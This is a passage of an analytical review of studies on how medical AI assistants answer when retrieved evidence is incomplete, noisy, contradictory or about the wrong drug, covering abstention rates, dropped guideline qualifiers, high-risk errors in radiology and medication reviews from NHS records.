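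Kim and colleagues' "unsupported" class combines useless passages with passages that come close to an answer. The self-care list comes close, since it gives accurate advice about headaches in general. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tests whether models treat the two kinds differently. One of its questions asks which disease lovastatin treats. The reference answer is familial hyperlipidaemia, an inherited form of high blood fats, but the page given to the model mentions only hyperlipidaemia, the broader condition.

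The models chose from five diseases or the option "Not enough information to tell". Some pages contained only the disease's family, and others contained neither the disease nor its family. Abstaining was reasonable in both cases, but the three main models abstained much less often when the page contained the family.

| Model | Abstained when the page had neither | Abstained when the page had only the family |
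|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% |

The two groups of pages came with different questions, and some questions are easier than others. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared each group with its own closed-book results. If *A* is the rate of abstention, the effect of a family-only page relative to an uninformative one is

$$\Delta = \left(A^{\text{page}}_{\text{family}} - A^{\text{closed}}_{\text{family}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{page}}_{\text{neither}} - A^{\text{closed}}_{\text{neither}}\right) = 14.7 - 28.5 = -13.8 \text{ points}$$

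The models were much more cautious after reading an uninformative page than with no page. A nearly informative page increased their caution only half as much, and slightly more than half of the extra answers they gave were wrong. These results are averages across models, and Qwen2.5 7B showed almost no effect after correction.

A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the page. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 questions whose pages named the exact disease. In one version they replaced the disease with its family, and in the other they deleted the sentence that named it. The models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the page named the family than when the sentence was deleted, and this time all three models showed the drop. For moxifloxacin, an antibiotic, the page mentioned only pneumonia, yet every model tested chose a specific bacterial pneumonia, in some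 cases with a stated probability of almost 100%.

When the models wrote free text instead of choosing an option, none gave the exact disease if the page named only the disease family. Between 17.5% and 45% of the answers gave the family instead, matching the page's level of detail. For the woman with the headache, the equivalent is general headache advice, though this is only an analogy because the questions were about which disease a drug treats, not about conditions on advice. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones.

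Kim and colleagues describe a similar error by GPT-4o. When the model had retrieved passages and was asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, it answered 400 mg. Several of the passages came from studies that used 400 mg as the standard single dose, for instance to compare versions of the drug. The model presented a dose that researchers had chosen for an experiment as a general safety limit.

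### Accurate answers that mislead

Wong and colleagues argue that an answer can be accurate, cite good sources and still leave a patient with a false belief. They think these systems interpret questions too literally. Someone who searches for the symptoms of a disease probably assumes that the disease exists. A doctor would correct that assumption if it were doubtful, but a system that only lists the symptoms confirms it.

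One study ran 178 searches on Google, recording its AI summaries, and on Perplexity, a search engine that writes cited answers. Its list of conditions included 13 diagnoses that most of the medical literature treats as disputed. When the search was just the condition's name, both systems mentioned the dispute every time. When the search was for the condition's symptoms, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%. Both systems could evidently find information about the dispute, but a small change in the search's wording often removed it from the answer.

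Answers to searches about the complications of 28 medical procedures omitted even more. Google gave figures for how rare the complications were in 4% of answers and mentioned the procedure's benefits in 6%. Perplexity did so in 5% and 10%, respectively. Wong and colleagues also asked why each procedure is safe and why it is dangerous, then divided the number of web pages the two answers shared by the total number of distinct pages behind them. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, so a worried patient and a confident one would mostly receive different evidence about the same procedure.

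One objection is that people should get what they ask for. A patient who looks up complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested context makes an answer longer and gives the user less control. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, that health literacy doesn't fully protect against this, and that researchers and clinicians have separate tools. The objection has some merit for lists of complications but is weaker for the disputed diagnoses, since few patients would want to read about symptoms without learning that doctors doubt the condition exists. GPT-4o did most of the labelling in this study, with checks by the researchers, and nobody measured what patients came to believe.

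A public case in January 2026 involved the same kind of omission. The Guardian had searched Google for the normal range for liver blood tests. The AI summary gave many numbers with little context and did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*, the Irish Examiner's republication of the Guardian's story. A patient who compared a result with the wrong range could take it for normal and skip a follow-up appointment. The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity that had noticed the problem in early 2025, pointed out that many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage. The summaries also did not mention that someone can have serious liver disease despite normal test results.

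Google removed the summaries for two of the searches. Variants such as "lft reference range" still produced them, and Google said it was reviewing those. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* quotes the company as saying its clinicians found that in many instances the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. The charity disagreed, saying the ranges shown could differ drastically from the correct ones. Even if Google's defence is true, the summaries could still mislead, because a range that is correct for one group of patients can be wrong for another. The news reports describe a risk but do not identify a patient who was harmed. Doctors would be less likely to be misled, since they know that ranges differ and can check the one that applies to the test.

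### Qualifiers lost from text the model did have

In Google's case, the search may have missed the qualifier or the model may have dropped it. Experiments can distinguish these two failures by giving the model the right text. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments. The researchers collected 1,709 recommendations that had changed between successive versions of a clinical guideline. They gave 14 models the old recommendation with the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and asked for the updated recommendation.

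GPT-5 then judged each answer on three criteria. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the general direction of the change, was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new guidance, and fully incorporated the revision only if it included every clinically important part.

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (best of the 14) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
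| Qwen3-4B (small open model) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Even when given the new text, the best model left out or distorted something important in more than a fifth of its answers. The judge also assigned each imperfect answer a main error type. One type, "critical qualifier omitted", means that the omission materially changed the scope, conditions, strength or interpretation of the recommendation. Zeng and colleagues list it among Qwen3-4B's common errors, along with minor omissions, partial revisions, and mistakes about the strength of a recommendation or the patients it covers. An answer that omits a critical qualifier can't count as fully incorporating the revision, so this error type accounts for some of the 41.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers that fell short.

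Two surgeons reviewed 300 answers and judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision. They judged 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect. The other 83 left something out but were still consistent with the new guideline.

Qwen3-4B was less likely to fully incorporate longer recommendations, with the odds falling by about half for each standard deviation of extra length. Long recommendations usually contain more conditions that an answer can omit. The instruction to answer concisely and Qwen3-4B's 256-token limit may also have contributed. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence, full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

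Summaries of research also lose qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the study supported, which often arise when a summary omits a detail that limits the scope, such as who took part. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. This trend may not have continued, because the comparison stops in early 2025 and the most recent models did best in Zeng and colleagues' tests. The tasks also differ, since a summary has to leave things out, while an updated recommendation should keep every condition.

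*CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment using the manual for Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers wrote 33 questions and put each to 20 models with the right passages, with the right passages plus distracting ones, and with only misleading passages. The models made errors even when they had the right passages. For example, many said that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. The question is difficult because, under the manual's rule, therapists typically don't comment on the content but may comment on things like how long the patient wrote.

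This is useful as a control, because better retrieval could not have prevented these errors. The size of the problem is less clear, because only ten questions were yes/no, only five were open-ended, and the main results table does not separate the three conditions. Most models got every multiple-choice question right, and most of the visible errors were on yes/no questions. Zeng and colleagues' much larger study is better evidence that models drop qualifiers from text they are given.

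### How often models decline, ask or escalate

The safest response to a serious gap is often to stop and ask, or to send the person to someone who can help. Handler, Bedi and Shah at Stanford measured how often models fail to do this. They call the failure premature closure, a term doctors use for settling on a diagnosis too early. Their paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The models had no retrieved passages, so the results show how readily they hold back when information is missing, without the added effect of a partial passage.

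| Type of question | Number | Answered when they should have held back (range across the five models) |
|---|---|---|
| US exam questions with the correct option removed | 250 | 55–81% |
| African medical school questions with the correct option removed | 245 | 53–82% |
| Vague health questions with no sign of danger | 181 | 73–96% |
| Vague health questions that might be urgent | 180 | 5–36% |
| Requests that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe answers | 191 | 59–91% |

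The two rows of vague questions are the most relevant to patients. When a message contained signs of danger, the models usually advised urgent care. When it seemed harmless but lacked important details, they nearly always answered anyway. A message from the woman who mentions pregnancy, a severe headache and blurred vision would probably be in the first group, but it would be in the second if she mentioned only a headache.

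The 73–96% range overstates the danger because the judge counted any direct answer that did not seek clarification as a failure. One such answer, from Grok 3 to a patient with recurrent hand tremors, was incomplete, but it listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended follow-up care. The 30% average for ordinary health questions understates the problem because 250 of the 861 questions contained enough information that a direct answer could not count as a failure. On the other 611, the models answered too readily about 42% of the time. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, but a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, largely agreed with it.

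Models seem to abstain far more readily when abstaining is one of the listed answers, which it never is in a real conversation. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed the correct option from US exam questions, as did the Stanford study by Handler and colleagues. In Afrasyab's test, GPT-5.5 chose a wrong answer 12% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 18% of the time. In the Stanford study, the slightly older GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 did so 64% and 81% of the time. One small version step is unlikely to explain differences that large. Afrasyab added "None of the other answers is correct" to the list of options and told the models that such an option might be there, whereas Handler and colleagues let the models abstain only by leaving the choice blank.

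In another test, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the models detected that something was missing. As graded by models from other companies, Opus 4.8 gave a confident, unqualified answer in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. When GPT-5.5 graded its own answers, its rate was 14%. Some deletions left a question that the model could still answer. Others cut a message in the middle of a word, so a model might have detected the broken text without recognising that medical information was missing.

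Two independent clinicians were stricter than most of the judge models. They rated a sample of 50 of these answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged that 52% responded appropriately to the missing information, and the other judged that 70% did. The four judge models approved between 66% and 84% of the same answers. Of the 31 answers that all four judge models approved, the stricter clinician rejected about one in four as too confident.

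## What does a model say when its evidence is noisy, contradictory or about something else?

A search can also return the passage needed for a safe answer alongside text that misleads the model, or return only passages about a related drug or disease. Such noise seldom looks wrong, because each passage may be accurate and on topic. The model has to work out which parts apply to the question.

### One distracting sentence

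Most tests of noise count wrong answers without measuring how dangerous they are. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, a radiology study by Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, is an exception. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions, called RadSaFE-200. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and anyone can download them.

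Before any model answered, a radiologist judged the possible consequences of acting on each of the 865 answer options. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. In one question, a newborn girl's chest X-ray shows an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel, and the correct diagnosis is scimitar syndrome. Choosing total anomalous pulmonary venous return, a different malformation, is a high-risk error because that diagnosis calls for urgent surgical assessment. A close variant of scimitar syndrome is also a wrong answer, but choosing it would not by itself change the baby's care.

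Wind and colleagues measured confidence by putting each question to a model repeatedly, 20 times in most cases, and seeing how much its choice varied. If *p_a* is the share of runs that ended in outcome *a*, and a question has *n* options, then

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log(n+1)}$$

The extra 1 covers runs with no valid answer. A model that always makes the same choice has a confidence of 1. Dangerous overconfidence means choosing a wrong, harmful option with a confidence of at least 0.80. With four options and 20 runs, a model has to make the same choice at least 19 times to reach that level.

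Each model answered under six conditions. In the closed-book condition, it received only the question. Clean evidence added a short explanation by the radiologist, and conflict evidence added one distracting sentence to that explanation. Standard RAG supplied passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. In agentic RAG, a program split the question into parts, searched Radiopaedia for evidence on each answer option and wrote a structured report. Maximum context filled the prompt with retrieved passages up to the model's limit. The table gives averages over the 34 models.

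| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk error | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Clean evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard RAG | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic RAG | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The clean-evidence row is an upper bound because the radiologist knew the answer when writing the explanation. For example, one question asks which statement about treating narrowed leg arteries matches current guidelines. The correct option is that patients should take two antiplatelet drugs after a stent, and the clean evidence nearly repeats it by stating that guidelines recommend this. A search engine has to select passages without being given the answer, so this row shows what models can do with an ideal passage and isn't a realistic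 target for retrieval.

The distracting sentence is a mild test for a similar reason. For the stent question, it adds that the recommended duration of treatment may differ between types of stent. The rules for writing these sentences forbade anything that made the question ambiguous or the right answer wrong, and the helpful explanation was still included. Even so, high-risk errors rose by about a third and dangerous overconfidence by almost half. The absolute change is small, at 0.9 percentage points, or about two questions in 200 for an average model. Real noise is usually longer and often comes without the helpful explanation.

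Accuracy and safety diverge less in these results than the study's title suggests. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of wrong answers in every condition, so fewer mistakes generally meant fewer dangerous ones. The clearest exception is agentic RAG, which was 2.1 points more accurate than standard RAG but had slightly more high-risk errors. Dangerous overconfidence also returned to the closed-book level, with 18 models more overconfident under agentic RAG than in closed-book answering and 14 less. This is probably because the program wrote one report per question and all 34 models received it. A tidy report that favours the wrong diagnosis would lead many models to make the same mistake and repeat it consistently.

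### Confidence is a poor warning

A hospital that withheld the model's low-confidence answers would have to withhold many correct ones to stop most of the dangerous ones. In the closed-book condition, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. With agentic RAG, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. The distracting sentence made this slightly worse, because it raised confidence in high-risk errors from 85.4% with clean evidence to 88.3%.

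Wind and colleagues also tried taking the majority answer from repeated runs, which changed accuracy and the rate of high-risk errors by less than one percentage point. Combining three models did not reliably beat the best of the three. With standard RAG, all three chose the same wrong option on 6.5% of questions, so agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

Filling the prompt with as much retrieved text as it could hold barely improved accuracy over closed-book answering, and it increased the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds. High-risk errors fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.6%, but were still more common than with standard RAG, which uses a much shorter context.

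The high-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. In the closed-book condition, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. On one, about a child's brain scan, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option, so switching between these models would not have given a doctor the right answer.

The absolute rates depend heavily on who labels the options. A second radiologist, less senior and unaware of the first set of labels, marked 69% of options as high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. Their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The second radiologist also marked 269 of the first's 289 high-risk options as high-risk, so they mostly disagreed about borderline options. The comparison between conditions is probably more reliable than any single rate, but all the published results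 use the first radiologist's labels. The models returned only a letter, so the study can't show whether a written answer would have included a useful caution.

### Evidence about a different drug

Noise can be more dangerous when it comes from a closely related subject. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) study answers that present evidence about one drug as evidence about another. They call this deceptive grounding because the answer cites a real document and reports it accurately, but the document is about the wrong drug.

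In an example with two invented drugs, a doctor asks an assistant whether melvoxtan, a new heart failure drug, is safe for a patient with moderate kidney disease. The collection contains no study of that question, so the search returns a trial of tiroxtan, an older drug of the same class. The assistant cites the tiroxtan trial and replies: "Yes. In a 24-week trial of 412 patients with moderate kidney disease, 10 mg a day did not raise potassium."

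| Check on the answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the cited document exist? | Yes |
| Does it support the length and size of the trial? | Yes |
| Does it support the finding on potassium? | Yes |
| Did the trial study melvoxtan? | No |

A faithfulness check covers the middle two rows and would give this answer 100%. Under a strict definition of faithfulness, the answer should fail because the passage doesn't support any conclusion about melvoxtan. But the answer only implies the false claim that the trial tested melvoxtan, so a checker that splits the answer into separate statements may never test that claim. The passage may not reveal the error either, because text from the middle of a paper often uses "the study drug" instead of the drug's name. If the kidneys clear melvoxtan from the body but the liver clears tiroxtan, the doctor could give a dose that builds up to a harmful level.

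Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that varied the features of the retrieved documents in a controlled way. Under the conditions most likely to cause the error, it appeared in 8% to 87% of answers, depending on the model. Models with extra medical training reached 86.7%, so this training did not protect them. That test was deliberately difficult, but the team also examined a system already in use and found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, which clinicians have most reason to look up. New drugs have fewer documents of their own, which probably makes the search more likely to return documents about a related drug.

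In an experiment, the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, and the models no longer credited one drug with another's results. All the remaining failures were confabulations, in which the models made up support. The other drug's results therefore seem to determine the form of the error, and the underlying problem is that the model answers a question its documents can't settle. A filter that deletes the tiroxtan trial would remove the misattributed evidence, but the model might then give the doctor an invented trial instead.

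Caruzzo and colleagues built a check that detects this error by testing whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. It found 98.7% of the cases, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged contained the error. They report that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

Models can confuse drugs even without retrieved text. Drug names often share endings that indicate a class, such as "-olol" for beta-blockers, and *What's in a Name?* (2026) tests models on invented drugs whose names follow these patterns. The researchers examined 70 answers in which a model had treated an invented drug as real. In 55 of them, some or all of the information belonged to a real drug, often because the model took the invented name as a synonym for that drug. A model that already links similar names may be more likely to accept a retrieved passage about the wrong drug, but the experiment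 did not test this.

The same error can occur with diseases and populations. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) studied a general form of it in search agents outside medicine. The researchers changed a question enough to change its answer, then added documents that correctly answered the changed version. An agent fails if it gives that answer to the original question. For the pregnant woman, a passage about severe headache after birth would be this kind of document.

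### Sources that disagree

Sometimes the retrieved documents are about the right subject but reach opposite conclusions. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) pairs 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, with web documents to make 920 test cases. Each case has one document that supports the correct answer and one that supports the wrong answer, with an average length of 2,347 words. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o and of a small general model with and without extra medical training.

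| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 77.9% | 82.4% |
| Correct only | 97.5% | 70.0% | 91.1% |
| Incorrect only | 64.5% | 37.8% | 60.8% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 54.4% | 79.8% |

GPT-4o handled the conflict well when the correct document came first, but its accuracy fell by 13 points when the same documents were in reverse order. A developer can't fix this by always putting the correct document first, because some of the smaller models did better with it last, and the correct document isn't known in advance.

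The correct answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would nearly match GPT-4o without documents. The prompts that included documents also instructed the model to answer from them. When the only document was wrong, a model that followed it was doing as instructed, and GPT-4o's 64.5% means that it usually went against the document anyway. The result may therefore reflect how well the model follows instructions as much as its medical judgement. However, real assistants are often given a similar instruction because their developers want answers to follow the sources.

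Medical training helped Meditron3-8B use good documents and resist bad ones. But a second medical model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 41.5% when given only the incorrect document, lower than the 54.7% scored by the general model it came from. Given these scores and the deceptive-grounding results, a medical label is a poor guide to how a model handles noise.

*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) presents a larger benchmark, which attaches deliberately false supporting context to wrong options across 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy over 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Fabrications written as formal rules did the most damage, which is worrying for assistants that draw on guidelines, since guidelines are also written as rules. Models also tend to accept plainly implausible evidence, as Mo and colleagues found with toxic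 substances. Deliberate falsehoods are rarer in a hospital's own collection than on the open web, so the misleading-context benchmark is closer to the risk for patients who use a search engine.

### Old documents and word counts

Outdated documents are a common source of contradiction. *When Evidence Contradicts* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) studied this using Australian patient leaflets for 1,476 medicines. The leaflets supplied six standard questions about each medicine, such as why someone takes it and what side effects it has. Five models answered the questions from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, using five abstracts at a time, and the researchers compared the answers with the leaflets.

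There were three sets of abstracts: those that best matched the question, those that contradicted other abstracts most and those that contradicted other abstracts least. A language model trained to detect contradictions scored pairs of similar sentences. The main measure, ROUGE-1, is based on how many words an answer shares with the leaflet.

| Model | Best match | Most contradictory | Least contradictory |
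|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.151 |
| Gemma-3 (0.27 billion parameters) | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.140 |

Javadi and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 18.2% with contradictory abstracts, but the scores in the table show a fall of about 12% to 13%. Contradiction can't explain most of that fall. Averaged over the five models, the score was already 9% lower with the least contradictory abstracts, apparently because they matched the question less well. It was only about another 4% lower with the most contradictory set.

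The study also can't isolate the effect of an abstract's age, because its formula for choosing the best matches favors newer abstracts. The best-match set therefore differs from the others in both relevance and date. The researchers found more contradictions among recent abstracts than among those from before 2000, so filtering by date may not produce a consistent set. Zeng and colleagues' study, in which models saw the old recommendation alongside new evidence, provides better evidence on changed advice.

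Word overlap is a weak measure of medical harm, because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "take with food" and "do not take with food", can share most of their words. *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck* (2026) tests a system that drafts reports on CT scans. When the researchers replaced the retrieved context with sentences about abnormalities in the wrong organ, the score for clinical findings fell from 0.480 to 0.462, but one common word-overlap score rose from 0.496 to 0.513.

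### Too many irrelevant passages

The most dramatic figures on noise come from *Noise, Distraction, and Mitigation*. Rahat, Safowan and colleagues tested MMed-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, on 500 questions from PubMedQA, a set of research questions answered yes, no or maybe. The model scored 68.8% with the passage that people had matched to each question and 27.0% with no passage. With passages from an ordinary embedding search, it scored 42.6% with one passage, 20.8% with five and 17.6% with eight, so it did worse with five or eight retrieved passages than with none.

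Much of this collapse was a failure to answer in the required form. With eight passages, the scoring program could not find a yes, no or maybe in 59.6% of the replies. If those replies all counted as wrong, the remaining ones can be scored separately:

| Context | Accuracy over all questions | Replies with no usable answer | Accuracy among usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 26.2% | 37% |
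| Ideal passage | 68.8% | 2.4% | 70% |
| Eight retrieved passages | 17.6% | 59.6% | 44% |

Among replies that contained an answer, the model did no worse with eight noisy passages than with none. Those replies may have come from easier questions, so the last column doesn't prove that the passages helped. But it does show that the drop to 17.6% doesn't measure how often noise led the model to give a wrong answer. A muddled reply would serve a patient poorly, but the patient might be less likely to act on it than on a clear, wrong one.

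The test also combines noise with missing evidence. Rahat and colleagues drew the questions from one part of PubMedQA and built the search collection from another, so the search apparently never had access to the abstract behind each question. A program then sorted 165 questions that the model got right with the ideal passage and wrong with one retrieved passage by type of failure, and no medical expert checked the results. The retrieved passage was on the topic but did not contain the answer in 41.8% of cases, contradicted the correct answer in 37.6%, and was irrelevant in 13.9%. In the remaining 6.7%, the model's reply had no usable answer.

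Adding worked examples of how to reject contradictory evidence and keep to the three permitted answers to the prompt raised the model's accuracy with five passages from 20.8% to 59.6%. The researchers adjusted this prompt by hand in response to the model's replies, so it might do less well on new questions. But such a large gain suggests that much of the original loss of accuracy came from this model's difficulty with the task format.

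The problem also affects general models and larger ones. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five general models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 100 PubMedQA questions. For each question, a language model had judged that the retrieved documents contained enough to answer it. The researchers then mixed in 20 unrelated documents. With documents from a keyword search, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 66% to 26%, below its 41% without retrieval. All five models did worse with the mixture than with no documents, whichever search method had supplied the relevant ones.

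The same study found milder effects on multiple-choice exam questions. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B did best with 25 or more retrieved documents, while Mistral-7B got steadily worse after three. Some models may have done well with that many because documents that a search ranks 25th are usually still related to the question, unlike the 20 that the researchers added. The number of documents a model can be given before its answers get worse evidently depends on the model and the kind of noise.

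Poor passages can harm larger models' answers more because these models already know more. Ren found this when testing how guideline passages affect answers to HealthBench, a set of health conversations scored against criteria written by doctors. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. All the PubMedQA models are from 2024 or earlier, though, and the newer and more varied group in the radiology study gained an average of 2.5 points from standard RAG. A collapse to 17.6% is a warning about small offline assistants with untested prompts, and we should not expect it from a current leading model.

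### Is missing evidence or noisy evidence worse?

Four of these studies allow a rough comparison because they tested the same questions with good evidence, no evidence and some form of noise. The figures are accuracy scores, and those from Nourbakhsh and colleagues are averages over the five models with keyword search.

| Study and model | Good evidence | No evidence | Noise added to good evidence | Noise alone |
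|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and colleagues, 34 models | 94.1% | 73.5% | 92.5% | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 97.5% | 77.5% | 81.1–94.5% | 64.5% |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, five models | 50% | 41% | 29% | not tested |
| Rahat and colleagues, MMed-Llama-3-8B | 68.8% | 27.0% | not tested | 17.6–42.6% |

When the prompt contained a good passage, adding one distracting sentence or one opposing document did less damage than removing the good passage, but adding twenty irrelevant documents did more. Noise without a good passage could be worse than no retrieved text, as it was when GPT-4o received the wrong document, although a single retrieved passage still helped MMed-Llama-3-8B. These results don't support a general ranking because the amount of noise differs so much between the tests.

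Only the radiology study measured high-risk errors. Removing the clean evidence raised them by 9.4 percentage points, about ten times as much as adding the distracting sentence. The comparison is between no evidence and a very mild kind of noise, so it probably exaggerates the difference. The result still supports working on finding the right passage before trying to remove every distracting one.

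These tests also omit the case that matters most for the pregnant woman, where the model has a good passage that lacks one decisive qualifier. In Rayeed and colleagues' experiments, a nearly specific page made the models less cautious, so the "no evidence" column may understate the harm from a partial gap.

Misattributed evidence is easier to catch than a missing warning, because a doctor who opens the citation for melvoxtan can see that the trial tested tiroxtan. But a busy doctor may not open it, and a patient may not know that the difference matters.

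## What if the missing fact is about the patient?

Suppose the pregnant woman types only "bad headache and blurry vision, what can I take?" She leaves out the pregnancy because she doesn't know it matters. A perfect library of guidelines would contain the warning about pre-eclampsia, but not the fact that she is pregnant. Advice often depends on facts about the patient that better search of the guidelines can't supply, such as whether their kidneys can clear a drug, what else they take, what a wound looks like, or whether they have already had today's dose.

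What the assistant can do depends on where the missing fact is.

| Where the fact is | Example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| In a record the assistant did not retrieve | Her blood pressure at the last antenatal check | A search of her record |
| With the patient, who has not mentioned it | She is 32 weeks pregnant | A question |
| Beyond the reach of both | Her blood pressure now, if she has no monitor | Someone who can measure it |

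The same fact can be in a different row for another patient. An assistant connected to her maternity record could find the pregnancy without asking, and a woman with a monitor at home could measure her own blood pressure. If neither the patient nor the assistant can find out her blood pressure, the assistant should not wait for it, because her symptoms are reason enough to send her to someone who can measure it now.

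### Facts already in the record

Medical records are long enough to have the same search problem as guidelines. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2.1 million adults in north-west England. The median patient with any GP entries had 666 coded events, and one had 31,438. An assistant that retrieves only a handful of entries could easily miss a relevant kidney test.

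Normand and colleagues put each patient's whole coded record into the prompt of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, without using retrieval. They asked the model to find medication problems and propose a specific action for each. It had no access to guidelines or drug references, and the data did not include doctors' free-text notes. The results therefore show what a model does with a patient's record when no search has dropped coded entries.

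An experienced clinician reviewed the output for 277 patients. Normand and colleagues deliberately included many people with complex or risky prescriptions, so the rates don't describe ordinary patients.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Clinician found a problem | 206 |
| … and the model flagged a problem | 206 (100%) |
| … and it identified all the problems correctly | 121 (59%) |
| … and it also proposed the right action | 71 (34%) |
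| Clinician found no problem | 71 |
| … and the model agreed | 59 (83%) |

The model's output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 who needed no action. Among patients with a problem, it was fully correct for only about one in three.

The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate. The clinician saw the model's output while judging each case, so a problem they both missed would not have been counted. The model was also inconsistent. When the researchers ran it again on patients it had initially cleared, it flagged a problem 37% of the time.

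The researchers sorted 178 failures into five patterns.

| Pattern | Failures | Example of the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence despite uncertainty | 51 | Withhold methotrexate because it interacts with a painkiller, without consulting the specialist, although stopping it could cause a serious relapse |
| Standard guidance that did not fit the patient | 49 | Restart every heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier |
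| Misunderstanding how UK care works | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets as a duplicate, when together they made up the intended dose |
| Factual error | 25 | Treat a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, as if it contained clopidogrel |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. Normand and colleagues conclude that more medical knowledge, from retrieval or extra training, would not fix most of the failures. This is plausible, but they did not test a version with retrieval. A passage on how to stop amitriptyline might well have prevented the error with that drug, even though they class it as a failure to think through the process.

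Some other failures also had causes outside the model's reasoning. The coded data did not include patients' goals of care, which would help explain why a frail woman was no longer taking her heart medicines. The prompt called for decisive action, ruled out referral to a specialist unless the model stated what needed to happen, and gave the model no way to request more information. These constraints probably produced some of the 51 overconfident answers. They can't explain the ramipril error, because the prompt included an explicit statement that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose.

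A clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice without checking it, 43.5% would cause mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm because the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately without accounting for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. A GP can read the notes or phone the patient before acting on such a recommendation, but a patient who receives it directly might just stop taking the tablets.

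### Questions in the middle of a task

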